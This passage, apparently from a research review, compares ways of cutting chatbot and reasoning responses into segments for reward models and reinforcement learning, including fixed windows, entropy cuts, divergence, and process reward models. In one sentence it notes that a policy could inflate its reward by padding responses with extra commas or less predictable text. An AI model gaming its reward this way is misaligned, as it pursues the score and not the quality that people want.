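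These responses were short. A 35-token summary splits into seven groups of five tokens or four groups of up to ten, so the sweep covers almost the full range from one decision per summary to 35. The policies that Yin and colleagues trained wrote more than 500 tokens per response on hard queries. Ten tokens is a much smaller fraction of such a response, so the best window could be far longer.

### Fixed windows in a reward model

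No published study appears to have trained a reward model on fixed windows using preference pairs, and no independent team appears to have replicated MA-RLHF. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists equal-length chunks as one way to divide a response for a segment-level reward model, but warns that the boundaries may not fit the content. Yin and colleagues tried four entropy cutoffs but did not test a fixed window of similar length. Other work, including *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) and *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), uses fixed cuts in reasoning tasks to divide credit, not to train a reward model on preferences.

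Fixed windows would be easy to test. The reward model would output a score after every tenth token, and the rest of the training could stay as Yin and colleagues designed it. If a cut split a phrase, the model would still have the first part when scoring the rest, because it reads all the earlier text. But credit could go to the wrong window. With windows of four tokens, "Boil eggs for nine hours" would be cut after "nine", so a penalty for the wrong cooking time would fall on the window that starts with "hours". That window also contains the start of the next instruction, which would share the penalty.

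The last window can be shorter than the others, and a plain mean of the window scores would give a leftover full stop as much weight as ten tokens of explanation. Merging a short remainder into the previous window, or weighting each score by the number of tokens in its window, would fix this.

Fixed windows would have a clear advantage in a reward model because a policy could add segments only by writing a longer response. Under a punctuation rule, it can also add them by writing more commas, and under an entropy rule, by writing less predictable text. It may learn to do this if extra segments bring extra reward.

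## Whether a jump in uncertainty marks a new unit of meaning

The entropy rule needs more justification than a fixed window because it assumes that a model is uncertain mainly where one unit of meaning ends and another begins. If that assumption is wrong, the rule adds complexity and still cuts text into arbitrary, uneven pieces. Nearly all the evidence comes from studies of mathematical reasoning or of agents (models that use tools over many steps). Several of these studies use entropy to decide where to branch, which means returning to an uncertain point and sampling a different continuation, rather than to divide up rewards.

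### What high entropy can mean

A model can be uncertain about what to say next, about which of several words to say it with, or about how to format it. If the next token settles which idea comes next, its entropy is exactly the sum of two parts:

$$H(\text{token}) = H(\text{idea}) + H(\text{token} \mid \text{idea})$$

The second part is the average uncertainty about wording and formatting once the idea is fixed. The entropy rule uses only the sum of the two parts. If three ideas are equally likely and each can begin with only one token, the entropy is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, well below the cutoff of 1.75 in Yin and colleagues' main experiments. If each idea could begin with either of two equally likely words, the entropy would be ln 6, or 1.79, and the rule would cut. Six equally likely synonyms for a single idea also give 1.79, although the meaning isn't in doubt.

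This invented answer to a question about building a bookshelf has four clauses: "The shelf must be sturdy, so use 18 mm plywood. Measure twice, cut once." The entropies in the table are also invented. After the first token, every token not in the table is below the cutoff.

| Token | Entropy (nats) | What the model is choosing between | Cut at 1.75? | Starts a clause? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
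| sturdy | 1.8 | Near-synonyms such as "strong", "solid" and "robust" | Yes | No |
| so | 2.2 | A consequence, a reason, an exception or another requirement | Yes | Yes |
| 18 | 1.9 | Ways to write one thickness: digits, words, a fraction, bold type | Yes | No |
| Measure | 2.4 | Many possible next instructions | Yes | Yes |
| cut | 0.1 | Almost nothing, because the saying is so familiar | No | Yes |

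The segments are "The shelf must be / sturdy, / so use / 18 mm plywood. / Measure twice, cut once." The choice of synonym puts a cut before "sturdy" and the choice of format puts one before "18 mm", both in the middle of a clause. The reward model then has to score "The shelf must be" before there is anything to judge, and that score gets a fifth of the weight if the response's reward is a plain mean of the segment scores.

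The last segment has the opposite problem, since it contains two instructions. That probably does no harm with a proverb, which people can judge as a whole. It could matter more with a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." A model trained on thousands of these may predict every word after "sorry" with near certainty. The apology and the refusal would then share a score, even if people object to only one of them.

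### Forks and boundaries

The most encouraging evidence that a jump in uncertainty marks a new unit of meaning comes from *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which studied entropy in mathematical reasoning. About 80% of tokens had low entropy and mostly continued an existing thought. The other 20% included many of the points where the reasoning could go in different directions. Entropy often spiked at connectives such as "however", "thus" and "wait". A connective usually opens a clause, so a cut just before one would usually be sensible.

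Zheng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore*, built a training method on this finding. The model writes a solution, and the method splits it into blocks at the tokens with the highest entropy. It then samples several new continuations from each split and uses the share that reach the right answer to estimate how promising the solution was at that point. The paper describes the blocks as semantically meaningful and supports this with a chart of frequent tokens with high average entropy, adapted from Wang, Yu and colleagues.

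A chart like that shows that some connectives tend to have high entropy, but not how many other spikes fall inside a clause or how many clauses begin without a spike. *ARES* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports problems of both kinds in models that reason about text and images. High entropy often fell on punctuation, formulas and function words, while "but" and "however" sometimes had very low entropy despite marking a major turn in the argument.

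A good place to branch may also be a bad place to cut. In "Boil eggs for nine minutes", the number is a real choice of content, so it makes sense to use extra samples to try other numbers. But a cut before "nine" leaves the segment "Boil eggs for", which is not a complete unit of meaning. Even a perfect filter for synonyms and formatting would keep that cut, because the uncertainty there is about content.

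Entropy seems to be a good guide to where solutions diverge, but solutions need not diverge where units of meaning begin. Two branching experiments fit this distinction. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Tree*, sampled several solutions to each problem as branches of a tree, and found correct answers much more often when they branched at high-entropy tokens than at random ones. Cao, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *TreeAdv*, used a similar tree during training, and tried branching wherever a full stop was followed by a line break instead of using entropy. These are real boundaries in the text, but accuracy improved less in the later stages of training than it did with entropy.

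There is less evidence on preference-trained reward models. Yin and colleagues judged the coloured segments in their Buddhism and earthquake examples to be meaningful units, but gave no count of good and bad cuts in a larger sample.

### Entropy compared with divergence

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GEAR*, tested entropy against another signal. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics and tool use, and compared the model being trained with a copy of itself that had the correct answer in its prompt. For the token at position $t$ in the model's response, the divergence is

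$$d_t = \ln \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to that token and $q_t$ is the probability that the informed copy gave to it. If the model gave "So" a probability of 40% and the informed copy gave it only 5%, the divergence is ln 8, or about 2.1. Entropy measures how unsure the model is, whatever it writes next. Divergence measures how much less likely the token would have been if the model had known the answer. A model can be confidently wrong, with low entropy and high divergence, or undecided between two equally good phrasings, with high entropy and almost no divergence.

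The method, GEAR, rescales divergence to run from 0 to 1 within each response. A segment starts where divergence exceeds 0.1 and ends at the first token whose entropy is more than 1.5 times the entropy at the segment's start. Every token in a segment gets the first token's divergence, and tokens outside segments keep their own. GEAR then adjusts the advantage that GRPO, which has no value function, gives to the whole response. High divergence shrinks a token's advantage by up to 10% in a successful response and enlarges its penalty by up to 10% in a failed one.

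GEAR improved on GRPO in both kinds of task. On a test that required several tool calls, the smaller model's score rose from 34.6% to 42.3% and the larger one's from 38.3% to 53.7%. The next table shows the smaller model's results in mathematics when its segments were formed in different ways.

| Segments | Accuracy on held-out training-style problems | Accuracy on MATH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (GRPO) | 67.6% | 83.6% |
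| None, but each token weighted by its own divergence | 68.3% | 84.4% |
| Cut at tool calls | 68.2% | 84.0% |
| Cut by entropy only | 68.5% | 85.6% |
| Cut by divergence only | 69.1% | 84.5% |
| Start by divergence, end by entropy (GEAR) | 73.9% | 87.9% |

Li, Huang and colleagues criticise both entropy and divergence as signals. Entropy fluctuates from token to token, and they found that it broke coherent reasoning into short, noisy fragments. Divergence produced a few tall spikes, often on words like "So", "But" and "Therefore", and merged long stretches of reasoning into overly large segments. They based these judgments on plots of individual solutions and don't report how many segments each rule made or how long the segments were.

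Entropy and divergence were each slightly ahead on one of the two tests, so the accuracy figures don't show that entropy makes worse segments. The large gain from combining the two is sensitive to the settings. Raising the entropy multiplier from 1.5 to 1.7 reduced accuracy on the held-out problems from 73.9% to 69.3%, almost to the level of divergence alone. Raising the divergence threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 had the same effect. The versions with only one signal used the thresholds chosen for the combined method, so separate tuning might have helped them.

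Some of the fragmentation may come from GEAR's version of the entropy rule rather than from entropy itself. The entropy-only version also compares each token with the start of its segment, so a segment that opens on a nearly certain token ends almost at once. In the earlier egg example, a segment starting at "minutes", with an entropy of 0.1, would end at the next token, a comma with an entropy of 1.2. A segment starting at "Boil", with an entropy of 2.6, would run to the end of the sentence. Yin's rule avoids this problem by using one cutoff for every token.

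Divergence would be hard to use with preference data because most open-ended requests have no single correct answer to put in the prompt. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest using a learned verifier or preference-based criteria instead. The preferred response from each pair could also serve as the reference, but it is only one of many good answers, so divergence might spike wherever another good response used different words. That would bring back the synonym problem.

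### Filters for unwanted spikes

Other researchers who used entropy added filters to it, and their reasons are some of the best evidence about what the raw signal detects.

Cao, Ruan and colleagues found that some high-entropy positions in mathematical text mainly reflected formatting. They keep a list of tokens at which the method never branches, whatever the entropy. The list includes white space, brackets and the control symbols of LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas. The method also can't branch until the response has passed a delimiter, such as a full stop and line break.

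Wei and colleagues were concerned that a model's uncertainty at words like "the" and "it" may reflect sentence structure rather than the argument. They therefore check the attention weights of the most likely next token, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. If all of these weights are below a threshold, the method doesn't branch. They didn't test the method without this filter, so its contribution is unknown.

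Chen, Guo and colleagues refine the use of token entropy in two ways. When counting high-entropy tokens, they keep only those in a fixed vocabulary of words such as "but", "therefore" and "thus". They built this vocabulary by asking GPT whether each candidate was relevant to reasoning. When deciding where to branch, they average entropy over several consecutive tokens, so that a single high-entropy token isn't enough to trigger a branch. Averages over four to eight tokens identified "reasoning-critical" tokens better than single-token entropy did.

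GEAR's accuracy on the held-out problems fell from 73.9% to 68.7% when Li, Huang and colleagues ended segments by the average over eight tokens. The two results are compatible if averaging is good at finding uncertain passages but blurs their exact start and end points, which a boundary rule needs.

*PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to segment-level reward, because it uses entropy to choose segments for a process reward model to score. It takes the five highest entropy peaks in a mathematical solution and requires cuts to be at least ten tokens apart. If the peaks are at tokens 40, 44, 120, 125 and 300, the method works from left to right, keeps 40, 120 and 300, and doesn't replace the two it drops, which leaves four segments. When two peaks are too close together, it keeps the earlier one even if the later one is higher. A minimum gap is useful only if peaks tend to cluster,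 and a cluster of peaks within ten tokens is unlikely to mark several complete steps of reasoning.

The never-branch list, the attention filter, the fixed vocabulary and the minimum gap can only remove candidate boundaries. They can filter out false ones, but they can't add missed ones, such as a cut at a low-entropy "however" or in the middle of a memorised phrase.

### What carries over to preference-trained reward models

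High entropy should have the same causes in chatbot responses, though probably in different proportions. Mathematical solutions contain many formulas and explicit changes of direction, signaled by words such as "wait". Chatbot responses have more headings, bullet points and bold type, and more freedom in wording, so formatting and the choice between synonyms may well cause a larger share of the spikes.

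Yin's cutoff is fairly selective, which should help. Segments average 10 to 22 tokens, so about 5% to 10% of tokens start a segment, compared with the 20% that Wang, Yu and colleagues describe as high-entropy. But the tokens with the highest entropy aren't necessarily the most meaningful. An even choice between two opposite conclusions, such as "yes" and "no", has an entropy of only 0.69 nats, and a choice among many synonyms can have more.

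A false boundary also causes different problems in the two settings. In branching, it wastes a sample on a solution that differs only in wording. In a segment-level reward model that takes a plain mean, it reduces the weight of every other segment's score, even if the model learns to give fragments like "so use" a neutral score.

A list of formatting tokens and a minimum gap would be easy filters to add to Yin's method, since neither requires a correct answer. A fixed vocabulary of connectives would be less suitable, since many new points in a chatbot response begin with an ordinary noun or verb.

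Researchers could also test the assumption directly, without training a policy. Annotators or a discourse parser would mark the units of meaning in a sample of responses, and researchers would count how many entropy cuts fall on the units' boundaries and how many boundaries the cuts miss. Chen, Guo and colleagues came closest to this test, but they measured whether a token is critical to reasoning, not whether it starts a new unit.

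In the bookshelf example, the four entropy cuts match two of the three boundaries between clauses. Four random cuts among the 17 possible positions would match 0.7 of them on average. A real test would need to compare entropy cuts with both random cuts and cuts at punctuation. In this example, cutting after every comma and full stop would match all three boundaries and make no false cuts.

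## Whether placement matters or only segment length

Changing a boundary rule usually changes both where the cuts fall and how many segments a response has, as it did when Yin and colleagues varied the entropy cutoff. If the policy then improves, the cuts may be in better places, or the new segment length may suit training better. Comparisons on reasoning tasks have the same problem. When Li, Huang and colleagues averaged entropy over eight tokens in GEAR, the cuts came later and the segments became coarser, so either change could explain the drop in accuracy.

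### A fair test

A fair test would give every rule the same number of segments in each response and move only the cuts. In the earlier example, the entropy rule split a ten-token response into segments of three, three and four tokens:

Boil eggs for / nine minutes, / then cool them.

A control could use the same lengths in a different order, here four, three and three:

Boil eggs for nine / minutes, then / cool them.

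The two versions have the same number of segments, average length and spread of lengths. The spread matters because a plain mean weights short and long segments equally. Researchers would also have to retrain the reward model on each set of cuts, since unfamiliar cuts could put the control at a disadvantage.

Fixing the number of segments is straightforward. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) splits mathematical reasoning at markers such as newlines, then repeatedly merges the neighbouring pieces with the lowest combined entropy until a set number remains. Merging neighbours at random instead would produce a control with the same number of segments.

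No published study appears to have run such a test on a reward model trained on preferences. The closest tests all use tasks with checkable answers.

### Equal numbers of cuts in tool use

In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models to answer questions with a search tool and Python code. Each tool call creates two natural boundaries, one after the model writes the call and one after it condenses the tool's output into a short note. The last segment gives the answer. A value function estimates the chance of a correct answer at every boundary, and a segment's advantage is the change in that estimate across the segment.

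Suppose the chance of a correct final answer is 40% at the start, 70% once a search has returned the right page, and 20% after the model writes a note that omits the key fact. If the final answer is wrong, the search gets an advantage of +0.3, the note −0.5 and the answer −0.2.

With the 3-billion-parameter model, Kumar and colleagues moved the cuts to newlines or random tokens without changing the number of cuts. They trained a separate value function on each set of cuts. They also tried removing the boundary between the tool call and the note, which leaves fewer cuts. The scores are averages over three training runs, with 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. MuSiQue, the hardest of the five, requires several searches per question.

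| Where the cuts fall | Average of five benchmarks | MuSiQue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After each tool call and each note | 48.0 | 21.1 |
| After each note only (fewer cuts) | 46.0 | 17.7 |
| At newlines, same number as the first row | 43.6 | 15.6 |
| At random tokens, same number as the first row | 42.2 | 13.9 |

Random cuts scored 5.8 points lower than cuts at tool calls and notes. Kumar and colleagues also tested a version that kept the original cuts but measured each segment's credit against the final result instead of the next boundary. That version averaged 40.9, 7.1 points lower than the version with local credit, so cutting at random removed about four-fifths of the gain from local credit.

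This is strong evidence that placement matters, but for an unusual kind of boundary. A tool call brings new information into the text, and the raw output disappears once the model has written its note. A chatbot response without tools has neither event. As Kumar and colleagues point out, moving the cuts also stops the call and the note from getting separate credit, and losing that separation lowers performance by 2.0 points even when the other cuts stay in place.

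The comparison between newlines and random tokens is closer to the choice people face when cutting ordinary text, and the difference there was only 1.4 points. Even that difference may not come entirely from placement, because the experiment matched the number of segments but not the spread of their lengths.

### Low-probability tokens and fixed windows

Guo, Xu and colleagues tested cuts in ordinary text in *Segment Policy Optimization* (SPO). They trained RhoMath, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Their rule marks every token the policy gave a probability below 90% and ends a segment after five marked tokens. At each boundary they sample nine continuations and calculate the share that reach the right answer. A segment's advantage is the change in that share from one boundary to the next.

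They argue that fixed windows can waste samples. If every token in a short window was nearly certain, the chance of a correct answer is almost the same at both ends, so the nine continuations sampled at the second boundary add almost no information.

They compared their rule with cuts at line breaks and with fixed windows that split each solution into three segments. Their rule was the most accurate, at 56.7%, although it used the fewest samples. The fixed windows produced more segments than their rule did, so the segment lengths didn't match, but this probably didn't hurt the fixed windows. In a separate sweep, ending a segment after every two marked tokens was slightly better than after every five, and ending it after every 100 was much worse. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that placement matters, though the discussion gives only the ranking of the three rules, not the size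 of the gap.

SPO also limits how much the cuts could have contributed by updating only the marked tokens in each segment. Guo and colleagues tried the same restriction with GRPO.

| Method | Accuracy when all tokens are updated | Accuracy when only marked tokens are updated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO, one advantage per solution | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| SPO, one advantage per segment | 55.0% | 56.7% |

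Segments add 9.3 points when training updates every token, but only 3.1 when it updates just the uncertain tokens. Training can therefore get much of the benefit without cutting the solution. Placement could account for more than 3.1 points only if badly placed segments were worse than no segments.

An experiment with agents suggests that badly placed credit can be worse than evenly spread credit. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an importance score for each step to adjust the balance between credit for that step and credit for the whole task. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, this method succeeded 96.88% of the time. Shuffling the same scores among the steps reduced success to 88.54%, lower than the 93.05% from a fixed, equal balance. The steps didn't change, so the experiment doesn't test where to cut.

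Guo and colleagues themselves use fixed windows for long solutions. They reason that a segment of several hundred tokens will nearly always contain some uncertain ones, wherever it starts. With 600-token windows, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 73.6% of 500 competition problems within a limit of about 2,000 tokens, compared with 62.0% for GRPO. They didn't test other cuts here, but the result shows large gains don't require carefully placed boundaries.

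### High-entropy tokens and equal pieces

*GRPO-VPS* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts SPO's rule to entropy, so that each segment contains roughly the same number of high-entropy tokens, four on average. The paper trains Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH, a set of competition problems. To measure progress, it appends the known correct answer at each boundary and records the probability the model gives that answer. A segment earns extra credit if the probability rises and loses credit if it falls.

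Their control divided each solution into six equal pieces. The entropy rule learned faster, reached higher accuracy and produced shorter solutions than this control. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the full method solved 72.2% of the MATH test problems and GRPO solved 68.8%, so here too the whole benefit of segment credit was only 3.4 percentage points.

The numbers of segments didn't match in this test either, and it's unclear which rule made more. Wang, Zhu and colleagues say the control's six segments were more than their own rule produced. But they list a threshold of 0.95, and if that is a percentile, 5% of tokens count as high-entropy. With four high-entropy tokens per segment, their rule would make one segment for every 80 tokens. That is about 30 segments in a solution of 2,391 tokens, the average length they report for this model on MATH. The control's segments would then have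 been much longer, and length alone might explain the result.

### When evenly spaced cuts fail

*Segmental Advantage Estimation* (Gong, Yi et al., 2026) changes how PPO combines its value estimates in reasoning tasks. It applies the discount $\lambda$ only at segment boundaries, not at every token, and places a boundary at any token with a probability below 20%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 40.98% on four sets of competition problems, compared with 38.89% for the best version of ordinary PPO.

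Using a 4-billion-parameter model, they then varied the probability threshold from 5%, which cuts only at very surprising tokens, to 90%, which cuts at every token that isn't nearly certain. Their method beat the baselines at every setting, so segment length doesn't seem to need careful tuning. They also mention that evenly spaced cuts failed to improve sample efficiency in preliminary experiments, but give no figures.

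That failure is surprising, because their theory predicts that evenly spaced cuts should help. They prove that the bias in the first token's advantage is at most

$$\alpha e^{T/\beta}\left[1 + \frac{1-\lambda}{e^{M/\beta}-\lambda}\right]$$

where $T$ is the length of the response and $M$ the length of each segment. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how the value function's errors grow with distance from the end. With $\lambda$ at 0.95 and $\beta$ at 100, for instance, the bracket falls from 1.83 for single tokens to 1.32 for segments of ten. The proof assumes evenly spaced cuts, so nothing in the bound depends on whether they fall at meaningful points. If evenly spaced cuts really don't help, the theory is missing whatever makes the method work.

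The preliminary result also conflicts with Chai and colleagues' experiments on preferences, where fixed windows improved PPO about as much as grammatical groups did. The tasks and methods differ too much to say why.

Several later papers use these cutting rules without retesting them. *SHAPE* (2026) takes its cuts from SPO but, like GRPO-VPS, switches to entropy. Ding and colleagues cite earlier papers as evidence that entropy peaks reliably mark boundaries of meaning. The rule's popularity therefore adds little to the evidence for it.

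### Process reward models with low-confidence cuts

Process reward models allow a more direct test of whether placement makes rewards more accurate. *AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cuts solutions at the 2% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. To label a step, it samples eight continuations from the step's end. The label is 1 if any continuation reaches a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The reward model is then trained to predict these labels.

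The amount of labelling work depends heavily on the number of steps. In Liu and colleagues' programming data, solutions averaged 14.4 lines but only 5.69 low-confidence steps, so each needed about 46 continuations instead of the 115 that labelling every line would take. For mathematics, they report that producing their training data took less than 70% of the resources needed for Math-Shepherd and ER-PRM, two public reward models that score solutions at line breaks. Some of that saving comes from sampling fewer continuations per step, since ER-PRM used 16.

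In the test, each reward model chose the best of 64 solutions to school mathematics problems. A solution's score was its lowest score at any tested position. Each model scored the solutions twice, once at its usual positions and once at five random positions per solution.

| Reward model | Usual positions | Accuracy, usual positions | Accuracy, random positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdaptiveStep, from Llama | Low-confidence tokens | 90.45% | 90.22% |
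| ER-PRM, from Llama | Line breaks | 88.70% | 87.71% |
| AdaptiveStep, from Mistral | Low-confidence tokens | 85.82% | 86.96% |
| Math-Shepherd, from Mistral | Line breaks | 86.50% | 86.20% |

AdaptiveStep scored 1.75 points higher than the line-break model when both started from Llama, and 0.68 points lower when both started from Mistral. The models also differ in their training data and labels, so neither gap shows the effect of the cuts alone. Liu and colleagues didn't retrain their own model on line breaks, which would have been a cleaner comparison.

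The two rules cut in very different places. Only 2.7% of the low-confidence tokens in the Mistral data were newlines, while 29% were conjunctions and 21% were in formulas. If placement strongly affected reward accuracy, one rule would probably have won more clearly. Scoring at random positions also changed accuracy by little more than a point in any row, so the choice of solution depended little on where a trained model gave its scores.

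### Process reward models with entropy cuts

*More Bang for the Buck* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents EDU-PRM, a process reward model that combines cutting with labelling. As the model writes a solution, it normally takes the most likely token at each step. When entropy exceeds 1.0, the solution branches, with one branch for each of the two most likely tokens. This produces a tree of solutions, and each fragment gets its label from the correctness of the final answers that follow it. The branches serve as the sampled continuations, so labelling needs no separate round of sampling.

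They made 1.42 million training examples from 7,500 problems, with up to 100 solutions per problem. They estimate that this is 1.5% of the step-level data used to train Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a leading public model. For a fairer comparison, they also retrained Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, two methods that cut by fixed rules, on the same problems and base models. The table shows how often each 72-billion-parameter reward model correctly judged whether a solution was right.

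| Reward model | School problems | Competition problems (MATH) | Olympiad problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Math-Shepherd, retrained | 74.5% | 77.8% | 71.0% |
| OmegaPRM, retrained | 90.5% | 79.8% | 66.1% |
| EDU-PRM | 94.2% | 88.4% | 77.2% |
| EDU-PRM, random sampling between cuts | 71.0% | 76.4% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 96.0% | 87.8% | 79.8% |

EDU-PRM clearly beats both retrained rivals, but the fourth row suggests that the cuts are not the main reason. The version in that row still cuts and branches at entropy spikes, but between them it samples tokens at random instead of always taking the most likely one. That change alone lowers scores by 7.5 to 23.2 points and puts the model slightly below Math-Shepherd on all three sets. How the solutions were generated therefore mattered a great deal, and entropy cuts gave no advantage when the tokens between them were sampled at random.

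The advantage also depended on model size. With 7 billion parameters, EDU-PRM scored between 51.7% and 56.2%, close to guessing on these balanced sets and below Math-Shepherd on each of them. Cao, Chen and colleagues didn't test random cuts or fixed windows, so the effect of placement can't be separated from that of segment length in their results.

### What changes when the labels are preferences

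All these methods can measure what happens at a boundary because the answer is checkable. In one of SPO's examples, a model calculating the value of 24 maple trees at $300 each multiplies by 600 instead. The first digit of "600" is a low-probability token. Suppose six of nine continuations from just before the number would reach the right answer, and none from just after it. The difference shows how much the number reduced the chance of a right answer, and cuts just before and after it would assign that reduction to its segment.

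A preference pair has only one label for two finished responses, so it doesn't measure what changed at each cut. Researchers could estimate this by sampling continuations of a chatbot response and scoring them with a whole-response reward model, but that would take a lot of compute and carry over the model's errors. A well-placed cut may therefore help less with preference data than with data that measures the change at each cut.

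The argument about wasted samples doesn't apply to segment-level reward models either, because they can score every segment in one pass over the response, whereas each extra boundary in SPO requires nine continuations. But if the segment scores are combined with a plain mean, moving a cut can change which response ranks higher, an effect that placement doesn't have in SPO. Placement could therefore matter more or less with preferences than in reasoning tasks.

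We still don't know how much of the gain from segment-level reward models comes from placement. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, entropy segments beat punctuation segments by 5.5 points, but segment length could account for all, some or none of that. The best available guide is the tool-use experiment, where cutting at newlines did 1.4 points better than cutting at random, about a fifth of the 7.1 points gained from local credit. For ordinary text, a fifth is probably a better guess at placement's share than the four-fifths that depended on cutting at tool calls and notes, but this estimate comes from one small model answering questions with checkable answers.

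## Whether the reward model must be trained on the same cuts

Testing boundary rules takes a lot of compute if every rule needs its own reward model. Yin and colleagues conclude that segment rewards require a segment-level reward model, which suggests training it on the same boundaries that will later be used to reward the policy. The alternative is a model whose score is meaningful after every token, so that builders can choose the cuts later. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) describes a way to train one.

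### Two pairs of swaps

Yin and colleagues trained one reward model on whole responses and another on entropy segments, both from Phi-3-mini. During PPO they used each model in two ways, either to score every segment or to give one score at the end.

| Reward model trained on | Rewards given for | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, plain | Average answer, characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
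| Whole responses | Whole response | 27.05% | 29.07% | 2,164 |
| Whole responses | Each segment | 14.39% | 6.46% | 691 |
| Segments | Whole response | 27.15% | 28.20% | 2,079 |
| Segments | Each segment | 31.05% | 34.53% | 2,257 |

The whole-response model was very bad at scoring segments. The policy trained on its segment scores had a lower length-controlled win rate than the starting model's 18.89%, and its answers were about a third of the usual length. It kept its general abilities, averaging 70.7 on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, about the same as the other policies.

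The opposite swap did not cause a similar drop in performance. When each model gave only a final score, the two policies performed almost equally well, so training on segments had little effect on the usefulness of the model's scores for finished responses. The gain from 27.15% to 31.05% came from rewarding the segments separately.

Qiu and colleagues made the same two swaps with sentences. The table shows how often the policy from their full method beat each alternative.

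| Opponent | Win rate of the full method | Length-controlled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 79.1% | 62.0% |
| Whole-response model, rewards for each sentence | 76.5% | 59.5% |
| Sentence model, one reward at the end | 55.8% | 53.4% |

The whole-response reward model again did badly when used to score pieces of a response, and the policy trained with it was barely better than the starting model. Using the sentence-level reward model to give a single final reward hurt performance much less.

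Neither pair of experiments tests whether the cuts have to match. The experiments swap segments for whole responses, but nobody trained a reward model on one set of segments and then rewarded a policy on another. The results show that a reward model needs some training on unfinished text before it can reward pieces of a response, but not whether a model trained on sentences could reward entropy segments. In mathematics, Liu and colleagues' process reward models lost little accuracy when they scored solutions at random positions.

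Qiu and colleagues also trained a version without the special marker that shows the reward model where each sentence ends. Its policy won 45.96% of comparisons with the full method, or 49.98% with length control, so marking the boundaries explicitly made only a small difference.

### Scores for unfinished text

The swaps probably failed because a whole-response model is never trained to score unfinished text. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on finished responses can give partial responses any score. For example, it could output 0 after every token except the last and still fit the preference labels perfectly.

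Real reward models come close to this. Nikulkov trained ordinary reward models on about 72,000 preference pairs and tested them on held-out pairs, using the score halfway through each response. A model based on Llama 3.1 8B picked the better response 51.1% of the time, barely above chance, compared with 92.6% when it used the final score. The root-mean-square change in its score from one token to the next was also about 3 points. A 3-point gap between two finished responses would mean a predicted 95% chance that the higher-scoring one is preferred.

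The very short answers in Yin's experiment may have a related cause. Yin's method adds up the plain scores of all segments. Li and colleagues, who first used entropy cuts to generate text, found that a whole-response model tends to give longer partial responses higher scores. Early segments may therefore have scored below average. If those scores were negative after normalisation, each extra segment would have lowered the total reward, so the policy would have earned more by stopping early.

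Normalisation may also be a cause, since Yin and colleagues don't specify which normaliser they used in the swap. Simpler normalisers hurt their full method nearly as much on the length-controlled measure, but they also made answers longer, so a poor normaliser would have had to affect length differently in the swap to explain the result.

Other studies get more useful scores from partial text. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) scored partial responses to 50 prompts from HH-RLHF and found that the correlation with the final score rose steadily as more of the response was included. But some prompts get higher scores than others regardless of the response, which would produce some correlation on its own. The study's DeBERTa reward model also takes its score from a marker at the start of the text, so it treats a cut-off response as a complete one. The models in Nikulkov's test instead had to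 output scores at tokens that had been ignored in training.

Results in mathematics fall between these two. In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (2024), an ordinary reward model got better at separating right from wrong solutions as it processed more of each solution, but it improved less steadily than a model also trained on partial solutions.

A whole-response model may also contain information that its outputs don't show. *RED* (2024) divides an existing reward model's score among the tokens so that their rewards add up to that score. According to Zhang, it estimates each token's share with a small regression on the model's internal states, and this works better in PPO than giving every token equal credit. But equal credit is a weak baseline, since it did worse than a single final reward in one of Cao and colleagues' experiments.

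Rashid and colleagues address this by training directly on partial responses. They cut both responses in a preference pair to the same length, keep the original label, and apply the Bradley–Terry loss at every length. With unlimited data, the gap between two partial scores then gives the probability that the first response will be better than the second once both are complete. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) also trains on partial responses, but drops pairs in which the scores for the partial responses contradict the label for the full ones.

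### Training every score to predict the last one

Nikulkov's method, temporally coherent reward modeling, keeps the usual loss on finished responses and adds two terms for the scores along the way. Write $R_k$ for the reward model's output after $k$ tokens of a response, and $R_K$ for its output at the end. The goal is

$$R_k = \mathbb{E}\big[R_K \mid x, y_{1:k}\big]$$

where $y_{1:k}$ is the first $k$ tokens. In words, the score at any point should equal the average final score of all the ways the response might continue.

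The first term, lookahead consistency, penalises the squared distance between each earlier score and the final one:

$$L_{\text{ahead}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \big(R_k - \bar R_K\big)^2$$

The bar means that training treats $\bar R_K$ as a fixed target, so it moves the earlier scores towards the final score and not the other way round. Squared error pushes the score of an opening towards the average final score of the responses that begin with it, because the model has to give that opening one score however the response ends. If half the responses with a certain opening end at 0.2 and the other half at 1.4, the score with the smallest average squared error is 0.8.

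The second term, smoothness, penalises the distance between neighbouring scores:

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k=2}^{K} \big(R_{k-1} - \bar R_k\big)^2$$

This pushes each score towards the average of the scores that could follow it. If every score equals that average, then every score also equals the average of the final scores that could follow it, as we can show by working backwards from the end. The later score must again be a fixed target, because otherwise each score would settle halfway between the previous score and the expected next one.

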